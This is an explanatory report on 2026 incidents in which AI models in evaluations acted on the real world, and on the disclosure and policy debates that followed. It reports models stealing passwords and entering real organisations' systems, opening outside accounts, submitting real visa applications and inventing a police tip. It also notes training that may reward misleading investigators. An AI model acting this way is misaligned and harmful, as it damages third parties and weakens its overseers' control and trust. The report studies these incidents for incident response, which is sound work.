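The records were more useful after the incident. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. These were 22 percent of all the tasks, but 93 percent of those the models discussed in their messages during the incident. This suggests that models were most likely to look for forbidden help when a task seemed impossible. Engineers can use this kind of finding, and OpenAI could make it because it knew the total number of tasks as well as the number that went wrong.

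### Searches of old test records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own security tests two days later, on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious, the model took passwords and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a harmful program that 15 outside systems ran, including one at a security company.

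Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helps run the tests. On July 27 Anthropic alerted Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that Irregular had told it on July 29 about a similar mistake that had let an OpenAI model exploit a real website. Anthropic's search probably led to this discovery too. Within two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, two AI developers and a testing company had found problems that none of them had previously disclosed. By contrast, TWA's pilots never heard about the other airline's near miss at Dulles in 1974.

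The search worked because Anthropic generally keeps records of these tests. If it had deleted them after 60 days, it would have lost the evidence from April before it started looking. The records also provided a denominator, which public incident databases lack. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to difficult security tests with some safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would do something similar for an ordinary user.

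Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed after further study of the records. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Its later assessment identified two recurring alignment problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. A short incident form filed in July would have recorded only the first explanation. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to the records for its own investigation.

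### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began a security evaluation on July 25. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. On July 28 its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test.

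Two of the 19 incidents involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's models. The OpenAI model opened accounts with outside services and made part of its test setup reachable from the public internet. OpenAI found no evidence that this affected anyone.

The instructions listed several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the models could use the internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause. Using live monitoring, the institute detected the activity in three days, whereas Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident. However, the institute did not tell OpenAI until August 3, six days after detecting the problem. OpenAI announced it the next day.

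### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic then extended its search to less serious events and to tests with intentional internet access. In one of these tests, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version didn't work, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead. The State Department received 20 visa applications this way. All were incomplete, so officials processed none of them. The department said nobody had hacked its systems.

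The published dates for the 20 visa applications conflict. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) places 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the model submitted all 20 between May and August 2026, and most other accounts give the same dates.

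If the later dates are right, the model sent 19 of the applications after Anthropic had disclosed its July incidents and stopped its security tests. The company had fixed the problem where it first appeared, but a related one continued in another kind of test. The applications hurt nobody, but they helped to show that the earlier precaution was too narrow. In October, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

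Another Claude model came across a website for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting of someone near the scene and submitted it. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached homicide detectives, but the false lead could have wasted their time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer or tester found it | When the affected party learned of it | When it became public |
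|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From July 10 | July 19–20 | Hugging Face detected it by July 16 | July 16; OpenAI's role July 21 |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | July 27, for the two Anthropic reached | July 30 |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | From July 25 | July 28 | Varied or unknown; OpenAI learned August 3 | August 4 |
| False murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
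| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

OpenAI had earlier reported unintended activity by its agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Transluce, an outside research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website by agents presumably connected to OpenAI.

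### Records that expire

The delays support the claim that data not recorded at the time cannot be recovered later. The Mitiga executive notes that organisations often keep security logs for only 90 days. Anthropic would have notified the victim of an April incident 88 to 117 days later, perhaps after the victim's own logs had been deleted. OpenAI notified the Australian government of one breach after 84 days, leaving less than a week to save the relevant records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

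The developer's records can show what a model tried to do, but the victim's logs may be the only independent evidence of what it changed or copied. Mitiga sells security services, so its executive has an interest in persuading companies to keep more logs, but the problem with the dates is real.

The public totals of these events are a poor guide to which laboratory is safest, partly because organisations count them differently. Anthropic treated four runs against one organisation as a single incident, while the UK institute counted 19 events in one evaluation. The Mitiga executive's own tally for the four laboratories is over 80, compared with the roughly 30 accounts they disclosed. A company that searches thoroughly for incidents will also seem more dangerous than one that never searches, much as Tesla's cars looked worse because the company collected crash data automatically.

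The injury or damage an event causes is a poor guide to whether it should be reported. The visa applications and the false tip caused little measurable harm, and the state and European reporting laws would probably not have required a report of either. But both showed that a model could mistake a test for permission to act in the real world. The same mistake could do far more damage if the real system controlled bank transfers or industrial equipment.

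### The cost of searching and disclosing

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in these announcements what its review cost. If a person spent ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the work would take about 23,500 hours, or a year's work for nearly 12 people. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days, so software presumably did most of the reading. If an automated search cost $2 per run, a figure made up for illustration, the total would be about $282,000, roughly what the American government estimates a victim loses in a typical cyber incident.

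Acting on the results probably cost much more than the search itself. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day its review began. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, isolated the model mainly responsible, paid for more monitoring and brought in outside investigators. These costs give a company a reason not to search, although most of the expense comes from fixing the fault, which the company ought to do anyway. Tests without internet access are also less realistic, so developers may learn less about how a model will behave once customers use it.

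The companies mostly accepted the need to disclose. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its findings and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. But it played down the October cases, describing their real-world impact as "minimal", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic also thought that the model behind the murder tip had been producing example text for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. The White House called the activity on government and other systems "unauthorized and fraudulent".

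Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, in some cases at their request. This protected them but made the company's account harder to check. The State Department and the Philadelphia police supplied details that Anthropic had left out of its report.

### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on October 4. Five days later, its leaders responded to Anthropic's disclosures with a statement telling companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, which they called "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the demand applied to all AI companies, but that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face.

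The statement cited no law, only a memorandum of understanding that the leading American laboratories had voluntarily signed with the administration in September. Trump described the memorandum as "morally binding". A company that wants government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway, but a small developer that did not sign has less reason to.

It is also unclear what "immediately" means. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip and another nine to tell the police. A deadline that runs from discovery could shorten only the nine days, and a company could avoid the duty to disclose by not looking for incidents. To shorten the 72 days, the government would have to require companies to monitor their tests or search the records regularly, which would cost more than filling out a form.

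The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of creating a process for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The officials commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until February 2027 to make its recommendations.

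Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. In a television interview on October 17, he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory reporting and said companies were responsible for what their products did. He also wanted candid discussions between government and industry that would not hold back development. Accountability and candor may conflict, because a company has less reason to be candid with officials who might punish it.

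### The October practices

On October 16, the federal agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. The rules can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

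This definition fits the 2026 incidents much better than one based on injury or damage. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident because the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government process. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The messages OpenAI's models left in May would probably have qualified as either a control incident or a near miss.

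It remains uncertain whether some cases meet the definition. Anthropic's models had instructions to break into a system, and the instructions set no limits on where they could look. A company could argue that an attack on a real website was a mistaken attempt to follow instructions, although it broke the implicit rule that the exercise was a simulation. The definition also depends on the word "significant", and the agencies have left a common way of scoring severity for future work.

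If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as a control incident, even if it causes serious damage. This distinction helps engineers separate a model's own failures from attacks on it, but a record of control incidents alone would omit many of the harms that users experience.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices specify what a company should keep, including the model itself, network logs, the model's written reasoning and the actions that safeguards blocked, as far as investigators need them. Both people and AI models from a different family than the one under investigation should check the main facts. The company should also replay the incident to confirm that its new controls would have caught it. Following these practices would be far more informative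 than writing the short description that California requires, but also more work.

A company that follows this advice will create records that its lawyers may worry about. The agencies' document does not explain whether investigations would be covered by legal privilege, the protection that lets a client keep communications with lawyers out of court. The review suggests involving lawyers early and reconciling the new records with privacy rules and existing schedules for deleting data. According to the review, the practices will likely also become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A firm that ignored these voluntary practices might therefore face trouble in a lawsuit.

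The agencies ask companies to voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, after making any reports that the law requires. Companies do not commit to anything by reading the document, so it is too early to tell how many reports the agencies will receive. NIST is planning further guidance on keeping logs and sharing evidence, and on harm from misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

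The clearest changes so far are inside the companies, which have isolated tests more tightly and increased monitoring. Anthropic has also changed its training. The government has issued voluntary guidance, made a demand with no stated penalty, and started work on a reporting process. Hoefer links this activity to Anthropic's October disclosures, but the agencies published their guidance only a week after those disclosures, so they probably started writing it before them.

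### Open models and agents run by others

A reporting system built around the largest developers would miss many incidents, as Matias and Zhang argue in their response to New York's law. The law covers models based partly on the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would pay more attention to how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. An agent built on a weaker model may do more damage with access to a company's bank account than a stronger model that can only answer questions.

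About half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. In September Meta released Muse, a system for agents that quickly gained more than four million users.

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct the incidents because they, or their testing partners, had records of the models' activity. The developer of an open model normally has no such records when someone runs the model on their own computer. If such a model had broken into Hugging Face, the company might have detected the intrusion but never learned which model was responsible or what its user had asked it to do.

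Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the companies that build models to those that deploy them. This would produce several partial accounts of the same event. The victim might find in its logs that an agent had copied a file, and the operator might have a record of the instructions the agent had received. Neither source is enough alone, since two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing.

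They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to minimise this. A model's written reasoning, which was important evidence in the OpenAI and Anthropic investigations, may therefore be misleading. There are also no agreed standards for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, so even honest companies could send reports that officials cannot compare.

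Requiring every business that uses AI to report would be expensive, and Matias and Zhang recognise cost as an obstacle. They propose shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, along with strong rules on documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. In Takáts's model of banking, cheap reports led to over-reporting only when fines were high. A free and simple channel without such fines would be less likely to cause over-reporting, although many operators of small agents might never use it.
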